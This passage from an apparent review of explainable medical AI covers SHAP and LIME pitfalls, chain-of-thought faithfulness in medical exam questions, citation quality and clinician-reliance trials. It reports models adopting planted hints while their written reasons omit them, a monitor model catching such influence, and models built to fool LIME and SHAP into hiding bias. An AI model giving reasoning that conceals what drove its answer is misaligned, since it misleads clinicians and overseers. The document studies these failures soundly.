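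People do use the scores this way in medicine. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the estimated survival benefit, which the score alone can't establish.

Their remedy is to test the model directly. To find out what model A would predict with a normal lactate, a doctor or developer can enter a normal lactate and rerun the model. Broader questions take more runs. In one of their examples, checking whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten pixels took about 20,000 runs, which is manageable for a computer but a lot for a doctor to do by hand. With that many runs, the test caught over 90% of the cases in which the model did respond, with no false alarms.

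### Artificial patients who could not exist

SHAP has to estimate what the model would predict without a given input, but most models can't run with a value missing. The sepsis example used normal values as substitutes, but the software usually takes values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP's substitute values as those that are likely given what is known about the patient, but they allowed the software to simplify the calculation by treating the inputs as independent. The software may then combine one patient's systolic blood pressure of 85 with another's diastolic pressure of 95, although diastolic pressure can't be higher than systolic. No such patient appeared in the training data, so the model's prediction could be almost anything, yet it still counts towards the average used to calculate the SHAP scores. LIME has the same problem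 when it changes related findings separately.

Using only realistic combinations creates a different problem, because a sign that the model ignores can get credit for the prediction. For example, suppose two signs always occur together and a model uses only one of them, predicting a risk of 0.50 if that sign is present and 0.10 if it is absent. If half of all patients have both signs, the average prediction is 0.30, which leaves 0.20 to divide between the signs for a patient who has both. Software that treats the signs as independent gives the full 0.20 to the sign that the model uses. Software that allows only realistic combinations gives each sign 0.10, because knowing either one reveals the other.

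*Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box* explains, in its discussion of brain scans, that the better version of SHAP depends on the purpose. Researchers who use a model to study how brain measurements relate to age may prefer the version that uses realistic combinations of inputs. Critics of that version object that it falsely credits irrelevant inputs. They recommend treating the inputs as independent, even though this means imagining that one brain region could grow or shrink separately from all the others. A developer checking what a model computes should probably follow their recommendation. Both versions are called SHAP, however, and a bar chart of the scores doesn't show which one was used.

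Scoring related inputs as a group avoids some of these difficulties. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, but that group scores can succeed. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* gives similar advice, such as summarising the trend in a laboratory value before calculating scores. Doctors lose some detail when inputs are grouped, but a single score for blood pressure is easier to defend than separate scores for systolic and diastolic pressure.

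### Lists that change or disagree

LIME normally draws a new random sample of variants each time it runs, so its explanation can change even when the model and the patient stay the same. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, because it gives distant variants little weight.

For Model A, LIME gives lactate 0.20 and heart rate 0.30 if the sample happens to leave out the variant with only a high heart rate, but 0.40 and 0.10 if it leaves out the variant with only a high lactate. The order of importance reverses even though the patient and the model are the same. A large sample is unlikely to miss one of four variants, but a model with 50 two-valued inputs has more than a quadrillion, and LIME typically tries a few hundred or a few thousand. Sampling-based versions of SHAP also vary between runs, but their scores at least approach fixed values as the sample grows.

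Different methods can also give different explanations of the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies, 21 of whom had encountered such disagreement. Almost all said that the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable, so they looked at whether the methods chose the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same sign.

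Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that assessed defendants from only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods tended to disagree more with more inputs and more complex models. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which regions of a photograph mattered (rank correlation 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

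The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to another group of practitioners and asked how they would resolve them. In 86% of the answers, the practitioners either relied on a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Many favoured SHAP. None of this work involved doctors, but they are unlikely to do better, because most clinical systems would show them a single list without indicating that another method disagrees.

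A similar comparison on medical data found even less agreement. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one input among patients and measures how much accuracy drops. The highest correlation between any two methods was 0.11. According to the paper, the three methods measure different things and there is no theoretical reason to expect them to agree. This explains the low correlations but doesn't help a clinician who wants to know which inputs mattered.

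Disagreement between models is less of a problem for SHAP. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* describes a study of intensive care mortality in which SHAP rankings differed considerably between models and often contradicted medical theory. As with heat maps, this may only mean that the models relied on different inputs, but it would still be unwise to draw medical conclusions from any one of them.

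When explanation methods disagree, a dishonest manufacturer can choose the most flattering explanation. It could also design a model so that its explanations hide how it decides. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely by race or sex but whose LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless. Their data came from criminal justice and lending, but hospitals and regulators have the same reason not to accept a manufacturer's feature scores as proof that a model doesn't discriminate.

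### Credit for variables unrelated to the disease

A model may need an input that by itself carries no information about the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of age and blood pressure. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at all ages. Blood pressure also rises with age in healthy people, so a model can detect the disease better if it corrects for age. Statisticians call an input like age a suppressor because it removes irrelevant variation from another input.

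In the following example, the model subtracts half the patient's age from their blood pressure. A result of 100 means healthy and 120 means ill, and half the patients are ill.

| Patient | Blood pressure | Model's result | SHAP score for blood pressure | SHAP score for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, aged 40 | 120 | 100 | −17.5 | +7.5 |
| Healthy, aged 70 | 135 | 100 | −2.5 | −7.5 |
| Ill, aged 40 | 140 | 120 | +2.5 | +7.5 |
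| Ill, aged 70 | 155 | 120 | +17.5 | −7.5 |

These scores come from Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models with independent inputs, which multiplies each input's coefficient by the input's distance from its average (here 137.5 for blood pressure and 55 for age). For the ill 40-year-old, the score for age is three times the score for blood pressure. Half the patients at each age are ill, but a doctor could easily conclude from these scores that being 40 is a risk factor or that old age protects against the disease.

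Other methods share this problem with SHAP. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) showed mathematically that most of the popular methods they analyzed assign importance to a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues include LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods affected. Tests that remove an input and check whether the model gets worse don't expose the problem, because the model in the example would get worse without the patient's age. Someone could also make the same mistake without any post-hoc method, just by reading that model's one-line formula.

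The scores correctly describe the model's calculation, which does subtract half the age, but they are badly misleading about the disease. Haufe and colleagues argue that people who use the scores to check a model against medical knowledge, or to discover new knowledge, assume that a high score indicates a statistical association with the disease. They recommend methods for which this assumption holds, such as scoring each input by how closely it varies with the model's result. In the example, that method would give age a score of zero. This would be a better guide for a medical researcher, but a developer who relied on it might not realise that a wrongly recorded age would produce a wrong diagnosis.

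### Reading a score as a cause

Like the chest drain, a high lactate is usually a consequence of the illness it helps to predict. Entering a lower value would reduce the predicted risk in both sepsis models, but removing lactate from the blood would not treat the infection.

Prescriptions can mislead in the same way. If doctors prescribe more drugs to patients with severe diabetes, a model may learn that patients on many drugs tend to have poor blood sugar control. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, a 2026 study of people taking GLP-1 drugs, warns that its most influential predictors may be markers of disease severity or complex treatment. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* also states that its SHAP scores don't establish what causes sepsis.

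These warnings are welcome, but a doctor using such a model would see only the chart, not the papers. Haufe and colleagues note that researchers have already used explanation methods in intensive care to look for possible treatment targets. Some of the targets they find may be suppressors or consequences of the disease, and changing those would not affect the disease itself.

### What SHAP does answer

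Defenders of SHAP can reply that it correctly calculates the scores as they are defined. Both sepsis models start at 0.10 and end at 0.60, and in both, 0.30 and 0.20 are the correct averages over the two orders. On this view, much of the criticism is about people using the scores to answer a different question.

| Question about a patient with high lactate | Does the SHAP score answer it? | How to find out |
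|---|---|---|
| How much did lactate add to the prediction, averaged over all orders of adding the inputs? | Yes, for the chosen baseline | Calculate the score |
| What would the model predict if lactate were normal? | Not reliably | Run the model with a normal lactate |
| Is lactate associated with sepsis? | No | Compare lactate in patients with and without sepsis |
| Would lowering lactate help the patient? | No | Run a clinical trial, or use other causal evidence |

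This is a good defence against the charge that SHAP is mathematically wrong. It also answers the complaint about causes, since no description of a model could settle questions about causes. It works less well for LIME, which, as Haufe and colleagues complain, has no definition of a correct score apart from the algorithm itself.

This defence is limited, because few doctors want to know an average over all orders of adding the inputs. They are more likely to want to know whether the prediction is sound or what would change it, and researchers have promoted feature scores for these uses since Ribeiro and colleagues' flu example. The German heart failure staff who preferred the SHAP chart liked it mostly because they could read it quickly, but reading a chart quickly also makes it easy to misread.

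### Tests on patients' data

If feature scores only need to describe the model, researchers can test how well they do so. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of neural network on a large public collection of hospital records to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, giving nine combinations of network and task. For about 1,000 randomly chosen samples, they removed the inputs that each scoring method ranked highest, and then those it ranked lowest. If the scores describe the model well, the first removal should change the prediction a lot and the second very little. They compared the methods with one another and with inputs highlighted at random.

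SHAP did better than random highlighting in all nine combinations, but LIME did worse than random highlighting in three. Integrated Gradients did better than LIME in all nine and better than SHAP in seven, although it is subject to the same impossibility theorem. A method that combines gradients with the network's attention weights did better still, but it works only on networks with an attention mechanism.

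The result for LIME may be somewhat too pessimistic. Fan and colleagues gave it 200 variants per patient, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues had used 5,000 when they timed the method on another kind of model. More variants would have taken longer, and Fan and colleagues already estimated that explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality task would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. They advised against using either for deep clinical models. Per patient, the estimates are about eight seconds for SHAP and less than two for LIME. A doctor could wait that long for one explanation, so the running time matters more to a developer who wants to check a whole population.

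SHAP and LIME can also become less consistent when the disease being predicted is rare, as many of the conditions that hospitals most want to predict are. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* tested both methods on British patient records, with lung cancer as the disease to predict. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* reports that, in that test, both became significantly less consistent as cancer cases became rarer relative to other patients.

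There is also evidence that SHAP rankings can be stable. *Ordinal Clinical Outcome Modeling with Temporal Validation to Support Hospital Capacity Planning* recalculated SHAP scores on repeatedly resampled hospital data, and the patient's condition on admission ranked first every time. The ranking stayed much the same in later data that the researchers had held back. This supports using SHAP to describe a model's behaviour across a hospital's caseload, but averages over many patients can be stable even if the scores for individual patients are not.

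For individual patients, the oncology paper that recommended grouping inputs also advises repeating the calculation on resampled data and reporting a range for each score. If lactate's score for one patient ran from 0.05 to 0.45, a doctor would have good reason not to give much weight to its top ranking.

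## Do a language model's written reasons explain its medical answers?

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on the question and on everything the model has already written. Reasons written before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, become part of the text the model works from, so they can affect the answer. If a user asks for reasons afterwards, the model writes an account to fit an answer it has already given.

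An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it, though it may still correctly describe what did. A chain of thought can influence the answer, but the model can also work from the question and may reach the same answer without using the written steps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give two reasons why the written steps can differ from the model's calculation. A network does many calculations in parallel, whereas prose presents one step after another. The network also often has several routes to the same answer, and the text usually describes only one.

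Researchers traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined remembered results for similar sums with some actual addition. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying. That method is correct, but the description left out the remembered results. A medical model could likewise recognise an exam question from its training data and justify the remembered answer with textbook physiology.

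A doctor would notice written reasons that the model didn't use less easily than a heat map that highlights the wrong part of the body. Written reasons nearly always mention relevant findings, because the model has learned from medical texts which findings go with which diagnosis. A doctor can spot a medical mistake in the reasons, but if they are medically correct, the doctor can't tell from the text whether the model used them to reach its answer.

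Researchers, too, often assume that a model's written reasons show how it works. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chain of thought. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 based a method or a safety argument on that assumption.

The main tests of this assumption date from 2023. Barez and colleagues report that Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasons never mentioned the pattern. Lanham and colleagues deleted or altered steps in the written reasoning, and the answer often stayed the same.

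### A deletion test on 150 exam questions

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, applied a deletion test to six models, using 150 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and listed the key clinical concepts behind it. The researchers then removed one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer:

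CFS = |{c ∈ C : A(q without c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

Here *C* is the set of cited concepts, *A(q)* is the answer to the full question, and *A(q without c)* is the answer with concept *c* removed from the question. The Causal Faithfulness Score (CFS) is 1 if every removal changes the answer and 0 if none does.

The worked example concerns a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had been exposed to lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had to choose the most likely finding on further evaluation. It chose low parathyroid hormone and cited DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can cause it.

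| Concept the model cited | Answer after its deletion | Counted as necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features (the jaw and palate) | Same | No |
| Cardiac anomalies (the single vessel) | Different | Yes |
| Maternal substance use | Same | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Different | Yes |
| Hypoparathyroidism (too little parathyroid hormone) | Different | Yes |

Three of the five deletions changed the answer, so the score was 0.60. Most scores were much lower. Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts were necessary in this sense. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones.

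Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but the models' lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. The researchers calculated overlap in the same way as for heat maps and outlines, so two lists of five concepts with one in common overlap by 1/9, or about 11%. They concluded that a correct answer, a consistent answer or agreement between models does not guarantee faithful reasons. They suggested that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language.

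### Why a surviving answer proves little

The results don't establish that models invented three quarters of their reasons. Suppose a patient has a fever, a cough, crackling sounds in the lung, a high white cell count and a shadow on the X-ray. A good doctor who considers all five findings will still diagnose pneumonia if any one of them is missing. The doctor would score 0 on this test, the same as a model that ignored all five. Diagnoses normally rest on overlapping evidence, and Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that a deletion can leave redundant clues in place.

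Redundancy could also explain why correct answers scored lower. An easy question contains many clues to the same diagnosis, so models tend to get it right and to give the same answer when one clue is removed. The study's figures fit this explanation. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, scored 0.035 on the easiest questions and 0.382 on the hardest, although there were only 23 hard ones.

Chance may also have contributed. When the researchers asked each question ten times without deleting anything, the models' answer consistency averaged between 73% and 96%. For the deletion test, the paper reports no control in which a model answered the unchanged question again. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, two runs will differ 32% of the time. Models are probably least consistent on questions they tend to get wrong, which would raise the score for incorrect answers. In the newborn's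 case, GPT-4o-mini also changed its answer after one of three rewordings meant to preserve all the clinical details.

It is also unclear what the researchers deleted in the newborn example to show that the concepts of DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism were necessary. Both are conclusions, and neither appears in the case as the paper prints it.

The 8.8% overlap is poor evidence that two models reached the same answer by different reasoning, because a model's own lists overlapped by only about 3% to 14% when it answered the same question repeatedly. The lists may vary a great deal from run to run, or the measure may count different wordings of one concept as different concepts.

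The six models answered 55% to 87% of the questions correctly, and none is among the strongest of late 2026. Somewhat stronger models didn't do better on a similar test. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to quote the part of the question supporting each reasoning step, then blanked out those parts one at a time. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. These models got 86% to 92% of the original questions right, so redundant clues could again explain much of the result.

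A low score is still a warning to a doctor who assumes that the listed key findings decided the answer. It doesn't show whether the model ignored those findings or had more evidence than it needed.

### Changing the patient

Researchers can also replace a detail with its opposite and check whether the written reasoning reflects the change. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed patients' ages and sexes, turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", and swapped words such as "acute" and "chronic". In the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of these edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer.

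Keeping the same answer after an edit was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. It is more worrying that the reasoning mentioned the new detail in only 10.5% of cases. A careful doctor might also not mention a change that made no difference, but some of the written reasons were plainly about the wrong patient. When a question about preventing acute mountain sickness was changed to ask about the chronic form, the model Llama-3.1-8B still discussed the acute form and recommended the same drug.

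Xu and colleagues also damaged the written reasoning and let the models continue from it. The median change in accuracy across 14 models was about zero. The models could still see the question, so they may have solved it from scratch. But the researchers also compared answers with and without written reasoning in nine models, and the median model was no more accurate with it.

The researchers call such reasoning "decorative", meaning it doesn't drive the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what drove the answer. Most of the models were small, and multiple-choice questions may need little written reasoning. Barez and colleagues note the opposing view that models need the intermediate steps on harder problems, which would make the text part of the calculation. A long treatment plan might therefore depend on its written reasoning much more than an exam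 answer does.

### Planting a hint

Testing a model with hints avoids the problem of redundant evidence. If the model answers correctly without a hint but switches to a wrong option when a hint points to it, the hint very probably caused the change, and faithful reasons would mention the hint.

Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to 100 exam questions, stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint named a wrong option, ChatGPT-5 chose it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two almost never did. Where the hint went unmentioned, a reader would have found a medical argument for a wrong answer and no sign of where the answer came from. The automatic search for mentions may have missed subtle ones, and Barez and colleagues note other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

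Real records contain misleading statements too, such as an old misdiagnosis that staff have copied from note to note. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) therefore compared the effects of a bare assertion of a wrong answer and a made-up clinical claim that supported it. They tested three models on 8,627 questions. GPT-5.4, the most recent, chose the wrong option 49% of the time after the assertion and 21% of the time after the false claim. The assertion had a large effect when the prompt attributed it to an authority, but almost none when it came from the patient.

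On a subset of 1,153 questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad checked whether the models mentioned the misleading statement. GPT-5.4's visible responses omitted the assertion 87% of the time and the false claim 52% of the time. The other two models, which anyone can download, also show their full chain of thought. It omitted the misleading statements in at most 19% of cases, although the final responses often left them out. The full chain of thought may therefore reveal an influence that is missing from the final response, but the companies behind the leading commercial models generally don't release it.

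The researchers gave another language model, the monitor, either the reasoning or the response and asked it to detect answers influenced by something outside the clinical evidence. At a threshold that produced false alarms on 5% of clean cases, the monitor caught 78% of the affected answers from the larger open model's reasoning. It never caught more than 32% from responses alone. The 78% figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the monitor's instructions after studying the same data.

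Even a model's full reasoning can pass on an influence without mentioning it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 chains of thought in which the smaller open model had adopted the wrong answer without mentioning the planted statement. They cut each one off at various points, attached the beginning to the same question without the statement, and let the model finish 30 times. The more of the text they kept, the more often the model reached the wrong answer. When the planted statement was a false claim, about the first third of a typical chain was enough to produce the wrong answer half the time, compared with almost three quarters when it was a bare assertion. The reasoning helped to produce the answer but was still unfaithful because it left out what had influenced it. The sample came from one small model, and some of the late rise after assertions may have occurred simply because the text was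 nearing its conclusion.

### Visible reasoning and deference

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that a visible chain of thought can encourage people to hand over their judgement. Phrases such as "First, I identify the relevant variables" sound like a person thinking, so the system seems able to weigh evidence on a doctor's behalf. The ability to think isn't enough reason to defer to it, since people wouldn't trust every thinking person to calculate a drug dose. On their account, users are likely to defer when they also believe the system knows more than they do, a belief encouraged by decades of claims that machines outperform experts.

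The paper also warns that users may infer broad ability from success at a narrow task. A doctor who has seen a model detect pneumonia well may trust it with a rare lung disease that nobody has tested it on. This mistake is easier to make if the model sounds as if it understands medicine, because a person who understood pneumonia would usually know something about other lung diseases.

This account is plausible, but it is a conceptual argument without new data, and Lack and colleagues say that chain of thought doesn't necessarily increase deference. Their recommendation to actively discourage people from asking models for reasons therefore goes further than their evidence. Trials with clinicians are needed to test whether reasons make them follow wrong advice. Lack and colleagues also want users' AI training to warn them about such reasons, but training may not be enough. *Augmentation or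 erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy.

Hiding the reasons would also remove information that doctors can use to check the advice. Barez and colleagues describe the view that a textbook explanation can help a doctor verify a diagnosis even if the model reached it another way. If the model recommends a drug because "kidney function is normal", a doctor who knows otherwise can reject the advice. The doctor is then judging the text as an argument about the patient. But an argument can omit evidence against its conclusion, and the hint experiments show how readily a model can argue for a wrong answer.

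### Citations that a clinician can check

A citation gives the doctor something outside the model to check. If an answer recommends a dose and cites a guideline, the doctor can open the guideline and see whether it recommends that dose, even if the model didn't use the guideline to reach its answer. For this to work, the source has to exist and support the claim, and the doctor has to check it.

Current medical tools seem to cite real sources. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for clinicians, returned for 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They didn't test whether the references supported the answers. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early evaluations, reports errors of interpretation even where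 the citations were accurate.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of four heart and diabetes guidelines, along with 222 artificial clinical questions, and told the models to back every claim with an exact quotation. Another language model then judged whether the quotations supported the claims.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations |
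|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted accurately, and nearly all its quotations supported at least part of the claim. When a quotation fell short, it usually left out a detail. For example, it might support the model's advice to start a drug but not its advice, in the same sentence, to repeat a blood test after a month. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of the model's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. So most of the unsupported details were in the guidelines, but the model had quoted too little. Developers can probably fix this more easily than they can make a chain of thought faithful.

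Public search tools do worse. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) studied the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, using 3,611 health questions. They estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that cited them. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the summary advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages did. Summaries were more likely to have no citations for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

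Better citations wouldn't necessarily make the answers right. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the sources supported a summary and how accurate it was by physicians' criteria. A summary can repeat a poor web page, or state something correct that its source doesn't contain. A guideline may also support a claim that doesn't apply to the patient, for example, because she is pregnant or takes a drug that interacts with the recommended one.

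Lack and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 1% of users clicked through from Google's summaries to verify them. Clinicians may be more careful, but they are often short of time. An exact quotation beside each claim would save them from searching a long guideline, though they would still have to notice when the quotation supports only part of the claim.

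## Do explanations help clinicians make better decisions?

Researchers have to test clinicians as well as models to find out whether explanations improve decisions, because a faithful explanation can be too slow or too confusing to use. Even an unfaithful explanation can help a doctor, for example by drawing attention to an overlooked shadow.

### Designing a fair test

A fair test of explanations keeps the AI's predictions the same and varies only whether clinicians see an explanation. If the comparison group has no AI, the predictions may account for most of the benefit. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had ten sonographers estimate gestational age. Seeing the model's predictions without explanations cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days.

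The test also needs cases where the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only correct advice, a limitation the paper acknowledges. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people follow it more often raises their accuracy, so an experiment like this can't detect harm.

Researchers have to score the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong separately, because an average can hide what happens when the AI is wrong. The clearest example is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which 623 members of the public without medical training judged whether skin photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right on ten of them. The table shows how much participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points,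 once they saw the AI's output.

| What people saw | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction with a Grad-CAM heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction with similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction with a language model's written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation had the best average result, but it also lowered accuracy the most when the AI was wrong. Its average was best because the AI made only two errors in 12. If people had reacted the same way to an AI that was right half the time, they would have scored about one point lower with the written explanation than with the prediction alone, and all four versions would have left them less accurate than they were on their own. The differences between the four averages were not statistically significant, but when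 the AI was wrong, accuracy fell significantly more with the written explanation than with the prediction alone.

Trust ratings have the same weakness, but researchers still rely on them heavily. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 did so mainly by asking people how much they trusted the system.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

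A doctor who agrees with the AI hasn't necessarily relied on it, because the doctor may have reached the same diagnosis independently. Researchers can tell by recording the doctor's diagnosis before and after the AI's answer appears. The informative cases are those where the doctor and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right.

| Doctor's first diagnosis | AI's diagnosis | Doctor's final diagnosis | Result |
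|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The AI's | Appropriate reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | Appropriate self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | The AI's | Over-reliance |

Two rates summarise the table:

under-reliance = wrong diagnoses kept / all cases with the doctor wrong at first and the AI right

over-reliance = right diagnoses abandoned / all cases with the doctor right at first and the AI wrong

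In these experiments, automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong, appears as over-reliance. An explanation clearly improves reliance if it lowers the rate of over-reliance or under-reliance without raising the other. If it lowers under-reliance but raises over-reliance, it has only made the AI more persuasive, and whether patients benefit depends on how often the AI is right and how serious each kind of error is.

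Experiments that ask doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the AI's answer may underestimate over-reliance in hospitals where that answer is already on the screen when the doctor opens the scan. Xu and colleagues found that people were more inclined to defer to the AI when they saw its answer before making their own judgement.

### A trial with a deliberately biased model

A randomised trial in 13 US states came close to the ideal design. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They estimated the likelihood that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each clinician was meant to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three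 with predictions from a systematically biased one. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see the AI predictions with or without image-based explanations.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| AI predictions | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
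| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Both results favour explanations, but neither is conclusive. With the standard model, clinicians who saw explanations gained 1.5 points more than those who did not, but the two confidence intervals overlap heavily. With the biased model, explanations reduced the loss by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to +7.2.

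This result leaves open whether explanations made a difference. The interval includes both slight additional harm and a recovery of more than half of the lost accuracy. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about nine times as many clinicians to detect an effect of 2.3 points reliably. The trial does give good evidence against the stronger claim that explanations of this kind protect patients from a biased model. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

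This matters for policy because regulatory guidance had recently called for explanations to limit the harm from models' errors. The trial used written cases and only one kind of explanation, so a different explanation might work better, or clinicians examining a real patient might notice more.

### What 51 imaging studies found

Reviews of the wider literature give a more favourable impression. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. The table covers the studies that measured each outcome directly.

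| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 (68%) | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong predictions | 6 | 2 (33%) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 68% figure overstates the evidence that explanations improve decisions, because Ud Din and colleagues counted some studies as positive when most of the improvement came from the AI's prediction, not the explanation. In one of these studies, by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the explanations, 31% were changes for the worse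 or otherwise incorrect.

Many of the studies were also very small, with ten or fewer clinicians taking part in 33 of the 51. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. The largest study compared counterfactual images with heat maps, but its 118 participants were not medical experts. The reviewers searched for papers that mentioned surveys or questionnaires, which may have favoured studies of clinicians' opinions, and their review does not include the respiratory failure trial.

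Only six studies tested safety directly, for example by including cases that the model had misclassified. In one, ten clinicians complied with the AI's predictions 86% of the time, even when the researchers had deliberately shown them errors. Both studies with positive results came from the same research group, had 10 and 16 participants, and used designs meant to make clinicians think harder. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar earlier cases in place of an explanation of the prediction. Their results provide little evidence about the heat maps that most of the 51 studies examined.

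The most direct evidence that more detailed explanations can make decisions worse comes from a study of breast cancer diagnosis by Rezaeian and colleagues. Twenty-eight clinicians used versions of an AI system that gave progressively more detail, from a confidence score to a map of the tumour's location and then a more elaborate map with confidence values. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the clinicians were less accurate with the more detailed explanations than with the simplest version, and found them harder to understand. Their trust did not change significantly, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the problem.

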